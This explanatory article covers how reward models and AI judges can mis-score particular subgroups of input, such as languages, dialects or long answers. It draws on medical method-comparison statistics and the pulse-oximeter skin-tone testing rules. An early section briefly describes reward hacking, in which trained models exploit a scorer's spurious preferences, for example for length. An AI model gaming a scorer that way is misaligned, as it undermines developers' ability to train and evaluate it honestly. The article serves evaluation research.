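# Finding where reward models and AI judges mis-score particular kinds of input, with method-comparison techniques from medicine

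## Why overall agreement can hide errors on one kind of input

Reward models and AI judges are AI systems that score the output of other AI systems. Developers use the scores to train and rank language models, which would otherwise require many human readers. Either kind of scorer can match human opinion well on average and still score one kind of input too high or too low, such as answers in one language, long answers, or answers to mathematics questions. Medicine has dealt with a version of this problem for decades, because hospitals often have to decide whether a new instrument can replace an old one. The statistical methods used in medicine only partly carry over to AI scorers.

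### Reward models and AI judges

A reward model is trained on human comparisons, in which people read two answers to the same prompt and say which they prefer. Developers fit the model to give each answer a number, the reward, so that preferred answers get higher numbers. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the usual formula, the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a person prefers one answer to another is 1 / (1 + e^(−g)), where g is the first answer's reward minus the second's. If g is 1, the probability is about 73%.

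Such single-number models remain the standard in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), according to *Open Rubric System* (2026). In RLHF, a language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers also use rewards to filter training data and for best-of-N sampling, which means generating N answers to a prompt and keeping the one with the highest reward.

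An AI judge is a general language model that is given grading instructions, a question and one or more answers, and prompted to return a score or a verdict. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) lists current uses of AI judges beyond benchmarks, including reward-model training, content moderation and industrial quality assurance.

### What a lopsided error does

If a scorer rates long answers higher than human readers would, training on its scores makes long answers more likely, whether or not they are better. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) describes standard reward models as prone to this kind of exploitation because they learn spurious correlations along with real signs of quality.

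Some errors are harmless for one use and harmful for another. Suppose a reward model scores every answer to a Swahili prompt one point too low. This doesn't affect which of several answers to the same Swahili prompt scores highest, since they all lose the same point. But if the best answers are picked from a pool that covers both Swahili and English prompts, good Swahili answers can lose to worse English ones.

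*Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) tested matched reward models on both uses. Some of the models learned each prompt's average human rating and some did not, and each selected the top 30% of answers across 1,123 prompts. At the larger of two model sizes, the models without the averages were slightly better at ordering answers to the same prompt (76.1% of pairs right against 75.3%), but the answers they selected had human ratings 0.118 points lower on a 0-to-4 scale. Common reward-model benchmarks compare answers only within a prompt, so they would have scored the worse selectors higher.

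A judge can also get the comparison between two systems wrong if its error rates differ between them. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) gives the example of a judge that passes 90% of good answers and fails 95% of bad ones. If those rates hold for both the old and the new version of a product, a true improvement of 2.0 percentage points is measured as 1.7. But if the judge passes only 87% of the new version's good answers, and 65% of that version's answers are good, the measured change falls by another 1.95 points (3% of 65) and the improvement appears as a loss of 0.25 points. Adding test questions makes this estimate more precise but doesn't correct it.

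That is a worked example, but current judges also differ in which systems they favour. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) had five judges from three providers decide 4,000 contests between chatbots on which human users had already voted. The rank correlation between each judge's ordering of nine systems and the voters' ordering ranged from 0.17 to 0.89. All five judges rated systems from Mistral and Alibaba lower than the voters did. Even small shifts in score matter, because less than half a point routinely separates competing models on leaderboards (*CyclicJudge*, 2026).

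### Difference, bias and the word "calibrated"

Every analysis starts from a reference score, usually the mean of several human ratings of the same item. The difference is the scorer's score minus the reference score, so a positive difference means the scorer rated the item too high. The bias is the mean difference over a set of items. Random error is the scatter of individual differences around that mean. Averaging over many items reduces random error but not bias.

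A subgroup is a set of inputs that share a property the analyst chooses before the analysis, such as language, dialect, task type or length. Differential bias is the difference in bias between two subgroups. If a judge scores English answers one point too high and Swahili answers one point too low, the differential bias is two points.

"Calibrated" is a more troublesome word, because researchers use it for three different things:

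- **Scores on the reference's scale.** A 7 from the scorer corresponds to a 7 from the human panel. *Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a field experiment with an AI grader, uses "calibration bias" for the grader's mean minus the human mean. The grader was too generous overall, and more so on one of its two tasks.
- **Probabilities that match frequencies.** Of the answers to which a model gives a 70% chance of being correct, about 70% are correct. Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, has this in mind when calling language models' stated confidence "notoriously poorly calibrated".
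- **A judge tuned to human taste.** Here calibrating means adjusting the prompt, the rubric or the training until the judge's verdicts come closer to people's.

Subgroup miscalibration means that a judge systematically mis-scores one subgroup relative to the reference, whether or not its overall average is right. For example, a judge tuned to human preferences can still score inputs in one language two points too high.

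### Correlation is not agreement

Researchers often validate a scorer by correlating its scores with human ones. The coefficient, r, is 1 when the points on a scatter plot lie exactly on a rising straight line, and it does not matter which line. Take five answers on a 0-to-10 scale and a scorer that is two points too generous every time:

| Answer | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human panel | 2 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 |
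| Scorer | 4 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 10 |
| Difference | +2 | +2 | +2 | +2 | +2 |

Correlation uses only deviations from each rater's mean. The panel's mean is 5 and the scorer's is 7, so both sets of deviations are −3, −1, 0, 1 and 3, and r is 1. Yet the scorer rates every answer 2 points too high. With a pass mark of 6, the panel passes two answers and the scorer passes four.

The statisticians Bland and Altman (1986), in *Statistical methods for assessing agreement between two methods of clinical measurement*, used skinfold calipers to show that two measurements can correlate perfectly without agreeing. The calipers measure a double thickness of fat. The correlation between their readings and half those readings is 1, though one number is always twice the other.

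Calculating the correlation separately for each subgroup doesn't solve the problem, because r also depends on how widely quality varies in the sample. *Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment* (2026) tested three judges on whether two database entries describe the same thing. Their overall rank correlations with human scores were 0.86 to 0.92, but on the pairs that did match, the correlations were only 0.23 to 0.41. The judges may have failed on this kind of input, but the human annotators had scored every matching pair high, and even a good judge would get a low correlation when the human scores vary so little.

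The mean difference has a blind spot of its own. Give the scorer the same five human scores in each of two languages, and let it err by one point in opposite directions:

| Subgroup | Human panel | Scorer | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 2, 4, 5, 6, 8 | 3, 5, 6, 7, 9 | +1 |
| Swahili | 2, 4, 5, 6, 8 | 1, 3, 4, 5, 7 | −1 |
| All ten answers | | | 0 |

The overall bias is zero and the correlation over all ten answers is 0.89. But the scorer gives 5 to a Swahili answer that people rate 6, and 6 to an English answer that people rate 5, so it ranks the two answers in the opposite order from people.

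A correlation of 0.89 would pass many validation checks. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) required at least 0.80 in the first step of its benchmark, which 36 of 54 judges passed. Only 27 also passed the second step, which measured actual agreement with human annotators, so this step catches judges that correlation misses. But it still pools all the items, which hides the difference between the two languages here.

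The overall bias can be small even when subgroup errors don't cancel out, because it is the average of the subgroup biases, weighted by each subgroup's share of the test set. If Swahili answers make up 5% of the items and the scorer rates them two points too low but is exactly right on everything else, the overall bias is only −0.1 points.

### Two judges that repeat themselves

*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, September 2026) shows how these measures can disagree on real scores. Tiwari tested two openly available models as judges, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, both small enough to run on a local machine. A small GPT-2 model wrote three answers to each of 100 questions, divided equally among factual knowledge, instruction following, mathematics, reasoning and writing. Nine people rated each of the 300 answers from 0 to 100. Each judge scored every answer three times with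 the same rubric, and Tiwari compared the mean of those three scores with the mean of the nine human ratings.

| | LLaMA-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with humans (95% interval) | 0.275 (0.145 to 0.405) | 0.340 (0.178 to 0.491) |
| Bias (95% interval) | +23.04 (20.30 to 25.72) | +9.54 (7.04 to 12.00) |
| Mean size of the difference, ignoring sign | 27.71 | 18.64 |
| Same score all three times | 97.3% | 92.3% |

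Both judges were far too generous, and both were almost perfectly repeatable. LLaMA-3-8B was more repeatable than the other judge, but its scores were further from the human ratings. *Point-of-Care Assessment of Kidney Function in Chronic Kidney Disease* warns that a medical assay can likewise have excellent precision and remain systematically biased. Asking a second judge would not have helped much either, because the two judges correlated more strongly with each other (0.531) than either did with people.

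The human raters agreed unusually closely, with a mean correlation of 0.967 between pairs, so noise in their scores explains little of the gap. (In the multilingual benchmark *M-GATE* (2026), the figure for human pairs was about 0.71.) However, both judges are small and old by the standards of late 2026, and one very weak model wrote all the answers, so we can't assume the 23 points apply to current judges. The gap between repeatability and agreement seems to persist in newer models. Han and Kim's five judges gave the same verdict three times in a row on 81% to 100% of repeated contests, but their chance-corrected agreement with the human vote (Cohen's kappa) was only 0.05 to 0.30. Part of that disagreement must be noise, since each contest had a single voter.

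Tiwari also broke the results down by category. LLaMA-3-8B's correlation with humans was 0.592 on factual questions and 0.026 on mathematics, where its mean absolute error was also largest, at 35.95 points. The breakdown does not include signed bias, so the differential bias is unknown.

The overall bias and the unsigned error for each category leave a wide range of possible category biases. Each category has 60 answers, so LLaMA-3-8B's five category biases must average its overall bias of +23.04, and none can be larger in size than the unsigned error for its category. Its bias on mathematics therefore lies somewhere between +12.6 and +36.0. Compared with the other four categories together, the judge could be 13 points harsher on mathematics or 16 points more generous. Even the direction of Qwen2.5-7B's bias on writing is unknown, because its overall bias of +9.54 is compatible with a bias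 of −21.7 on writing. The extremes are unlikely, but only signed differences by subgroup could rule them out.

*M-GATE* reports agreement between its judges and humans separately for languages grouped by how much text is available in each. Ratings from its panel of three judges correlated with human ratings no worse in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones, so agreement isn't always weaker on less common kinds of input.

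### What a method-comparison study is

In a method-comparison study, researchers measure the same patients or specimens with two instruments and analyse the differences between the paired readings. Bland and Altman's main example compared two meters for peak expiratory flow, the fastest rate at which a person can breathe out. Across 17 people, the readings had a correlation of 0.94 and a mean difference of 2.1 litres a minute. But the two readings for the same person could differ by as much as 80 litres a minute, too much for a doctor to use the meters interchangeably.

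Bland and Altman proposed plotting the difference between each pair of readings against their average and reporting limits of agreement, a range that should contain about 95% of the differences. The review *Statistical Methods Used to Test for Agreement of Medical Instruments* found this approach in 85% of the agreement studies it covered. Bland and Altman's example of good agreement was a pulse oximeter, which they judged on all its readings together.

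The reference is one of two parts of the analogy with AI scorers that need checking. A human panel's score is an opinion, and panels vary a good deal in how closely their members agree. The eight trained raters in *Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration* reached an intraclass correlation of 0.56, where 1 would be perfect agreement. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) shows mathematically that a reward model learns people's habits, such as liking familiar formats, along with their considered judgments. A scorer could therefore match the panel because it shares these habits, and where the two differ, the scorer could be right.

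Method comparison in medicine faces a similar situation. Bland and Altman assumed that neither instrument gives the certain truth, and reserved the word "calibration" for comparison with known quantities. They also pointed out that if the old method is noisier, even a perfect new method will disagree with it.

The harder problem is that a reward model and a human rater may not score in the same unit. Both peak-flow meters read in litres per minute. An AI judge with a 0-to-100 rubric at least shares a nominal scale with human raters who use the same rubric, but a Bradley–Terry reward model doesn't. Its training fixes only the gaps between answers to the same prompt, so adding 5 to every reward for one prompt and subtracting 3 from every reward for another would leave its predicted preferences unchanged. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep-learning theory, concludes that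 such a model is "not an absolute measurement device". Subtracting a human rating of 6 from a raw reward of 1.7 gives a meaningless number, so an analyst has to put the two on a common scale before speaking of bias.

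## How pulse-oximeter testing came to measure error by skin tone

A pulse oximeter is a clip, usually worn on a fingertip, that estimates how much oxygen a person's blood is carrying. For decades, an oximeter could pass the official accuracy tests even if it read higher on dark skin than on light skin. Regulators and standards bodies are now rewriting the tests to measure that difference directly. The new tests use most of the steps needed to check an AI scorer, such as defining subgroups, collecting reference values and deciding in advance how much bias may differ between subgroups. They are easier to follow than the AI case because an oximeter and its reference use the same unit.

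### What an oximeter estimates

Haemoglobin is the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, and oxygen saturation is the percentage of it that has oxygen attached. A pulse oximeter estimates saturation by shining red and infrared light through the finger and measuring how much of each gets through. This works because haemoglobin absorbs the two wavelengths in different proportions depending on whether it carries oxygen, as slides from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) show. Skin pigment probably changes the relation between the light and the oxygen level, according to *The Silent Saboteur*, a teaching case for clinicians.

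The reference is an arterial blood sample, which a laboratory instrument called a co-oximeter analyses directly. Clinicians write the finger reading as SpO2 and the blood value as SaO2, so the difference is SpO2 minus SaO2. Positive differences are usually more dangerous than negative ones because the patient appears to have more oxygen in their blood than they do, and a doctor may send them home or delay treatment.

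### Ten participants and one accuracy figure

In its 2013 guidance, the FDA recommended testing a device on around ten people, at least 15% of them with dark skin. *Reducing global inequities in medical oxygen access*, the report of a Lancet Global Health commission, points out that this meant about two people with dark skin per device, too few to detect a difference. The FDA also did not define "dark skin".

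The 2017 edition of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) oximeter standard required at least ten test participants. Accounts differ on what it required for skin tone. *Laser-based pulse oximetry eliminates pigmentation effects on oxygen saturation measurements* describes a requirement for two "darkly pigmented" participants, while Martin, Doidge and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters*, describe no skin-tone requirement.

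Under both rules, a device passed or failed on a single number, the root mean square accuracy or Arms. To calculate it, the tester squares every difference, takes the mean of the squares and then takes the square root:

Arms = √(mean of (SpO2 − SaO2)²)

Arms combines systematic and random error, because its square equals the squared bias plus the squared standard deviation of the differences. The FDA's limit on Arms was 3% and ISO's was 4%.

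A device can meet either limit despite a large error in a small subgroup. Suppose random error is 2.5 points for everyone, and the device has no bias on eight of the ten participants. If its bias on the other two is b, the mean squared difference is 2.5² + 0.2b². The device would meet the 3% limit with b as high as 3.7 points, and the 4% limit with b at almost 7 points.

The first reports of oximeters performing worse on darker skin are nearly 40 years old, according to Medical Brief's *Shortcomings of new FDA pulse oximetry guidelines*. A study in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, summarised in *The Silent Saboteur*, prompted regulators to act. It found that among patients whose oximeters read 92% to 96%, 11.7% of Black patients and 3.6% of white patients had a blood saturation below 88%.

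According to the FDA's draft testing guidance, *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025), the agency then issued a safety warning in February 2021. In November 2022, an expert panel told the agency that existing evidence showed the devices performed differently in patients with dark skin, and recommended a lower Arms limit and a standard way to assess skin pigment.

### The EXAKT study

In the EXAKT study, Martin and colleagues measured the size of the problem in five fingertip oximeters that England's National Health Service had supplied to covid patients for use at home. They studied 903 adults on ventilators in 24 intensive care units between June 2022 and August 2024. The patients already had a tube in an artery for routine blood tests, and just before each test, a member of the clinical team put two of the five oximeters on the patient's fingers and recorded the readings. The study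 collected 5,656 blood samples and 11,018 pairs of readings.

Many earlier studies had used race or ethnicity as a stand-in for skin tone, or had judged it by eye. Martin and colleagues measured it with a spectrophotometer, an instrument that records the colour of light reflected from the skin. They took four readings from the back of each patient's hand and converted them to an individual typology angle (ITA):

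ITA = arctan((L* − 50) / b*), in degrees

Here L* is lightness and b* is yellowness. Light skin has a high positive angle and dark skin a negative one.

People need to be assigned to the right subgroup because misclassification makes differences between groups harder to detect. In *The performance of 11 fingertip pulse oximeters during hypoxemia*, a commonly used colour scale often classified people as darkly pigmented when the instrument that measured skin colour did not.

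The researchers also recruited more patients with darker skin than a random sample would have included. The final group had 150 patients with dark skin and 305 with brown skin, the next category. The researchers had planned for about 900 patients because simulations suggested this would give at least a 90% chance of detecting a 1.5-point change in bias between ITAs of 28° and −30°.

At the same blood saturation, all five devices gave higher readings on average for a typical patient with dark skin (ITA −44°) than for one with light skin (ITA 46°), by 0.6 to 1.5 points depending on the device.

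All five also had proportional bias, meaning that the bias changed with the quantity being measured. They read too high at low saturations and too low at high ones. The extra upward shift on darker skin therefore increased the error at low saturations but could reduce it at high ones. Martin and colleagues reject the simple view that oximeters work worse on darker skin.

The consequences were much larger for missed cases. The home-monitoring scheme told patients to seek medical help if their reading was 94% or lower. Martin and colleagues counted how often a device read above 94% when the blood value was 92% or lower:

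| | Typical light skin | Typical dark skin |
|---|---|---|
| Low-oxygen cases missed, range across the five devices | 1.2% to 26.9% | 7.6% to 62.2% |

The miss rate was 5.3 to 35.3 percentage points higher on dark skin, or 2.3 to 7.1 times as high, depending on the device. False alarms were less common on dark skin, as expected given the higher readings there.

The patients were much sicker than the home users the devices were designed for. Critical illness can reduce blood flow to the fingers, which makes the skin-tone effect worse, so the differences may be smaller at home. Only 16% of the blood samples had an oxygen saturation of 92% or lower, and estimates for the most severe cases, below 88%, were imprecise.

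### Why a small bias causes many missed cases

A shift of about one point can produce a 35-point rise in missed cases because many readings are close enough to the cut-off for a small shift to move them across it.

In this example, a patient's true saturation is 91%, and a device's readings for this patient are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. Any reading above 94% misses the low oxygen. The table compares three hypothetical devices, each of which reads exactly one point higher on dark skin.

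| Average reading on light skin | Missed on light skin | Missed on dark skin | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.4% | 2.3% | 1.9 points |
| 92% | 9% | 25% | 16 points |
| 94% | 50% | 75% | 25 points |

The differential bias is the same in every row, but the increase in missed cases ranges from 2 to 25 percentage points. This increase depends on how many readings lie just below the cut-off, and therefore on the device's overall bias. EXAKT's results show this pattern, with the highest miss rates in devices that tended to read too high for everyone. The first row has the smallest increase in percentage points but the largest relative increase, about sixfold, so it helps to report both.

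The calculation isn't specific to oxygen, so it should also apply to an AI judge with a pass mark. If a judge scores answers in one language slightly too high, and many answers in that language deserve scores just below the pass mark, this small differential bias will cause it to pass many answers that people would fail, though a developer can't calculate how many from the bias alone.

A separate cut-off for patients with darker skin would probably not remove the whole gap in EXAKT. Martin and colleagues also estimated the probability that a device gives a lower reading to a patient with low oxygen than to one without. This probability tended to fall as skin got darker, which a constant shift in the readings would not cause.

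### Why Arms did not show the difference

Although the miss rates differed widely, Martin and colleagues found no clear and consistent pattern in Arms across skin tones. Random error made up most of Arms in their data, so a change of about a point in bias had little effect on Arms. For example, if random error is 2.5 points, adding a bias of 1.5 points raises Arms only from 2.5 to 2.9.

Squaring the differences also removes their sign. The next example assumes a random error of 2 points and a device that reads one point higher on dark skin. As in EXAKT, the device reads lower relative to the blood value when saturation is high.

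| Blood saturation | Bias, light skin | Arms, light skin | Bias, dark skin | Arms, dark skin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | −1.0 | 2.2 | 0.0 | 2.0 |
| Low | +0.5 | 2.1 | +1.5 | 2.5 |
| Equal mix of both | −0.25 | 2.2 | +0.75 | 2.3 |

At high saturations, Arms is better on dark skin. Over an equal mix of high and low readings, Arms is almost the same for the two groups, but their signed biases still differ by exactly one point. Reporting Arms separately for each subgroup would therefore not have been enough to show the difference in bias. Tiwari reported unsigned errors by category for two AI judges, and those figures have the same weakness.

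### The FDA's draft of January 2025

The FDA's draft guidance keeps an overall limit on Arms but adds separate limits on differential bias. In the laboratory test, healthy adults breathe low-oxygen gas mixtures that lower their saturation in stages towards 70%. This covers low saturations that are rare in hospital data, but healthy volunteers don't have the poor circulation that many patients have.

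The agency recommends quotas for both people and readings:

| | Recommended minimum |
|---|---|
| Participants | 150 |
| Paired readings | 3,000, with an average of 20 to 24 per participant |
| Skin tone | 25% of participants in each of three groups: levels 1–4, 5–7 and 8–10 on the Monk Skin Tone scale |
| Darkest group | Half with an ITA of −50° or lower on the forehead |
| Sex | 40% men and 40% women in each skin-tone group |
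| Blood saturation | 30% of pairs in each of three bands: 70–80%, 80–90% and 90–100% |

The Monk scale is a chart of ten skin colours that a tester compares by eye with the participant's forehead. The ITA quota adds an instrument check, so that a study can't fill its darkest group with people who barely qualify for it.

Without the saturation quota, nearly all the readings could come from well-oxygenated blood, leaving little data in the range where errors matter most. An AI test set could have the same gap if it contained plenty of answers in each language but hardly any bad ones, so quotas for quality as well as subgroup seem sensible.

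To pass, a device has to meet three criteria:

- Arms over all participants is below 3%.
- The largest difference in bias between any two of the three Monk groups is below 3.5 points at saturations of 70% to 85%, and below 1.5 points above 85%.
- The change in bias over a 100° change in ITA, measured where the sensor's light enters the skin, is below the same two limits.

The last criterion treats skin tone as a continuous quantity, so its result does not depend on where the group boundaries lie.

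The FDA recommends that manufacturers show all three results with statistical confidence, for example with a 95% confidence interval that lies entirely within the limit. A device with an estimated differential bias of 1.0 point and an interval from 0.4 to 1.6 would fail the 1.5-point limit. This puts the burden of proof on the manufacturer. Under an ordinary test for a significant difference, a study that was too small would probably find none, and the device would appear fair.

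The FDA also recommends that manufacturers exclude from the test anyone whose data they used to calibrate the device, and account for every enrolled participant and every missing or invalid reading. The equivalent for an AI judge would be to test it on answers that weren't used to tune its prompt, and to count the cases where it refused to answer or returned no usable score. Leaving those cases out could hide a problem if they were more common in one subgroup.

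The guidance was still a draft in October 2026. It had been on the "under construction" list in the FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026*. Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that finalising it was a second-tier priority for fiscal 2027, meaning the FDA aims to publish it if resources permit. Even a final version would be a recommendation, and manufacturers could propose another approach.

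### The ISO standard of April 2026

ISO finished its revision first. The third edition of its oximeter standard, *Medical electrical equipment* (2026), requires manufacturers to determine differential bias. It also requires more participants than the 2017 edition, with a more even spread of skin pigmentation, and lowers the maximum Arms.

The foreword lists these changes without figures. *Laser-based pulse oximetry* says the 2025 draft of the standard requires at least 24 participants, with six in the three darkest Monk levels and six in the lightest levels. A July 2026 MedTech Dive article about a Philips device mentions an ISO-recommended Arms level of 3%, which would be down from 4% in 2017.

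ISO defines differential bias as a "measure of the overall dependence of participant-specific mean bias to a factor". For skin pigment, the analyst averages the differences for each participant and then examines how those averages vary with pigment. Whatever is unusual about one person affects every reading from that person's finger, so twenty such readings are not twenty independent pieces of evidence about dark skin. Several AI answers to one prompt may be related in a similar way.

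### Thirty-four oximeters under four rules

The choice of rule makes a large difference to which devices pass. *Pulse oximeter performance and skin pigment* (2025) reports laboratory tests of 34 oximeters on groups of at least 24 healthy adults, at least a quarter of them with dark skin. The researchers applied the two older rules and the two new ones, as ISO and the FDA had described them when the study was designed. These are the results for groups of 24:

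| Rule | Measures used | Devices that passed |
|---|---|---|
| ISO, 2017 | Arms of 4% or less | 28 of 34 |
| FDA, 2013 | Arms of 3% or less | 22 of 34 |
| ISO, expected | Arms and differential bias | 21 of 34 |
| FDA, expected | Arms and differential bias | 1 of 34 |

Only 11 of the 34 devices had a more positive bias on dark skin than on light skin across the full saturation range, so the 33 failures in the last row don't mean that 33 devices are unfair to people with dark skin. Many of the other failures probably come from testing so few people. In the earlier test of 11 fingertip oximeters, nine did worse in the darkest group than in the lightest.

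A rough calculation shows why. Suppose a device's average error varies from person to person with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The margin of error on the gap between two groups, at 95% confidence, would then be:

| Participants in the two groups | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| 2 and 8 (ten in all, as under the older rules) | ±2.3 points |
| 6 and 6 (the darkest and lightest in the ISO draft) | ±1.7 points |
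| 38 and 38 (the FDA's minimum share of 150) | ±0.7 points |

With six people in each group, a device with no differential bias would typically get an interval from −1.7 to +1.7 and fail the FDA's 1.5-point limit. The study's other results fit this explanation, since more devices passed when the groups were larger than 24.

The researchers also used simulation to vary which participants were in the group. Eighteen of the 34 devices could either pass or fail depending on who was included, so a single result for one of those devices partly reflects chance in recruitment. The result of a small test of an AI judge could depend just as much on which prompts were included.

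### Objections to the draft

More than 50 organisations and individuals commented on the FDA's draft, and industry groups objected most strongly to the figure of 150 participants. Al-Faruque (2025), in *Stakeholders*, reports that the trade associations AdvaMed and MDMA both called it arbitrary. MDMA said the number was "based on the dataset of a borderline performing device" and lacked a detailed statistical justification.

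Both groups warned that testing laboratories could not handle studies of this size for the whole US market, and that shortages might follow. They wanted the FDA to adopt the ISO standard, with its 24 participants. The manufacturer Medtronic also asked for closer alignment. MDMA added that the FDA and ISO group the Monk levels differently, so manufacturers might need two sets of labels for one device.

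The industry groups have a point about a uniform minimum, because a device with little bias and consistent readings needs fewer test participants than a borderline one. The FDA itself says that the right number depends on the device's accuracy and the variability of the data, and it allows studies that adjust their size as results come in.

But a smaller study would make the FDA's test easier to pass only if the agency also dropped the requirement for statistical confidence. With 24 participants, even good devices would often fail if the requirement stayed, and some biased devices would pass by chance if it were dropped.

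Martin and colleagues suggest that the test may need stricter limits, because doctors and patients act on fixed cut-offs. The FDA would accept a differential bias of up to 1.5 points over 100° of ITA at saturations above 85%. In EXAKT, the worst device had a gap of 1.5 points over 90°, and smaller gaps also came with large differences in missed cases.

The strictness of the 1.5-point limit depends on the size of the study. With the ±0.7 margin in the example above, a device would need a measured gap below about 0.8 points to pass. But a manufacturer could narrow the margin by testing several hundred people, and then pass with a true gap of 1.2 points, about twice the smallest gap in EXAKT. The larger sample would make the measurement more precise, but it couldn't show that a gap of that size is safe.

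ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) also commented, pointing to factors besides pigmentation, McCarty (2025) reports in *ISO, IEC advise against simplistic approaches to pulse ox performance*. Al-Faruque reports that the American Medical Association wants labels to warn explicitly when a device has performed worse on some skin tones. Under the draft, a label would state whether the manufacturer had tested the device across skin tones, but would not have to disclose worse performance on some of them.

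## Choosing which kinds of input to test

Regulators knew to test oximeters on dark skin because earlier studies had pointed to a problem. The inputs to an AI scorer vary in language, topic, length, tone and much else, and few developers can afford enough human reference scores to test every variation, so they need a short list of subgroups. They need to choose it before collecting data, because anyone who looks through enough subgroups afterwards will find one that looks bad by chance.

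The kinds of input to test come from errors that researchers have already found in similar scorers, the decisions that the scores will inform, and a search for scoring errors that nobody has thought of. Researchers found most of the known errors with swap tests.

### How a swap test works

In a swap test, the analyst changes one attribute of an input, keeps everything else the same and compares the two scores. Clinical laboratories use a similar check, called an interference test, to find out whether a substance such as haemoglobin from burst red cells distorts a blood test. A technician divides one specimen in two, adds the substance to one part and the same volume of plain solvent to the other, and measures both. Apart from random error, any difference between the readings must come from the substance.

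The solvent is there because adding any liquid dilutes the specimen. Rewriting a text has side effects too. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite answers to make them longer, vaguer, more flattering, heavier in jargon or more like a list. The model then rewrote each altered answer to remove the added feature. The researchers compared the two rewritten versions, so any side effects of rewriting should have affected both.

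Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature, and the paper compared their majority vote with the preferences of four reward models and three AI judges. The reward models disagreed with the majority on 39.4% of pairs; random choices would give 50%. The paper calls this disagreement "miscalibration", but it doesn't show whether the models score a feature too high or too low, so it isn't a bias in the sense used here.

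A swap test can show that a scorer reacts to an attribute, but a human reference is needed to show that the reaction is too strong. Without the human votes, lists would look like a bigger problem than length, because the models preferred the list version 89.5% of the time and the longer version 60.1% of the time. But people preferred the lists about as often as the models did, and the reward models disagreed with them on only 12.6% of those pairs. Disagreement was above 50% for vagueness and jargon.

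Bharadwaj and colleagues then retrained the reward models on extra pairs in which the answer with the exaggerated feature was always the worse one. Average disagreement fell to 32.5%, but not for every feature:

| Feature | Change in disagreement with people |
|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.8 points |
| Jargon | −17.1 points |
| Length | −3.4 points |
| Flattery | +3.8 points |
| Lists | +4.7 points |

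Before retraining, the reward models already favoured flattery less often than people did, so training them to dislike it moved them further from human preferences. The three AI judges favoured it too often, choosing the flattering answer about 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time. Two scorers can therefore need opposite corrections for the same feature.

### The same answer for different users

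A swap can also change the prompt and keep the answer the same. In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) wrote pairs of prompts that differed only in describing a person as black or white, or as female or male. They used a reward model to score identical answers under both prompts. On average, an answer scored 0.243 higher when the prompt described the person as white rather than black, and 0.236 higher when it described the person as male rather than female.

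Two effects contribute to these averages. Answers that a model wrote for the white prompt scored 0.331 higher under that prompt than under the black one. Answers written for the black prompt also scored higher under the white prompt, but by 0.153. The average of these two differences, about 0.24, is a constant preference for the white prompt. Half the gap between them, about 0.09, is a bonus for answers scored under the prompt they were written for. For gender, this bonus was about 0.15.

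The constant preference, like a reward model's one-point deduction from every Swahili answer, matters only to a developer who compares scores across prompts. The bonus also affects training on answers to the same prompt, because it rewards a model for answering the two groups differently.

A person's race or gender should sometimes change the answer. Of the 2,582 pairs in the dataset, 1,737 were labelled as cases where it should make no difference. Another 379 called for different answers, such as a request for notable female or male filmmakers, and the remaining 466 could go either way. The researchers used only the 1,737 pairs to measure the reward model's bias. They acknowledge that the labels involve contestable value judgements, so it makes sense to settle the labels before seeing any scores.

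### Dialect and language

Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, used rule-based software to convert 1,843 prompts and their answers into African American Language. All 17 reward models they tested picked the preferred answer less often on the converted text, by 4 percentage points on average. The comparison assumes that people would prefer the same answers in both dialects.

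*The Dialect Tax* (Elle, 2026) found small score gaps between dialects, and their direction depended on the task. Ten reward models scored the same correct answers to reasoning problems written in either standard or African American English. On average across the models, the standard version scored 0.43 higher on algorithm problems but 0.08 lower on logic and 0.14 lower on planning, with no clear difference on mathematics. The models' reward scales differ, so these averages give more weight to some models than others, but every model scored the standard version higher on some tasks and lower on others. A single figure for dialect would have hidden this reversal, so an analyst may need to define subgroups by two properties, such as dialect and task.

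Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026) ran the largest language study in this group, *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*. They gave four AI judges and four reward models the same questions and answers in 23 languages, using professional translations. The judges' average scores differed by 0.4 to 0.5 points between languages on a 1-to-5 scale, with Hindi and Hebrew near the top and Italian, French and Spanish near the bottom. Languages with less text on the web tended to score higher.

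On safety questions, one reward model ranked 93% of pairs correctly in English and 87% in Ukrainian. But with a single cut-off score for all languages, it accepted 23% of the English answers and 67% of the Ukrainian ones. Testing only whether the model ranked pairs correctly would have missed most of the difference between the two languages.

Other studies disagree about the direction. *Fairness or Fluency?* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) cites four earlier papers in which judges gave lower scores to languages with less training data. In its own tests, most judges favoured English when choosing between an English answer and one in another language. Yin (2026) asked four judges to compare a good English answer with its Chinese translation in *Does the Judge Prefer English?*. The judges called between 82% and 98% of these comparisons a tie, and when they picked a winner, it was more often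 the Chinese version.

Studies are more consistent in finding that judges are less accurate outside English. In Yin's main test, translating a comparison into Chinese, or into a mix of Chinese and English, changed 10.7% to 14.4% of verdicts, and all four judges were most accurate in English. Zhou, Luo and colleagues found the lowest accuracy in Swahili and Yoruba. The gap with English was smaller for mathematics and engineering than for psychology and business.

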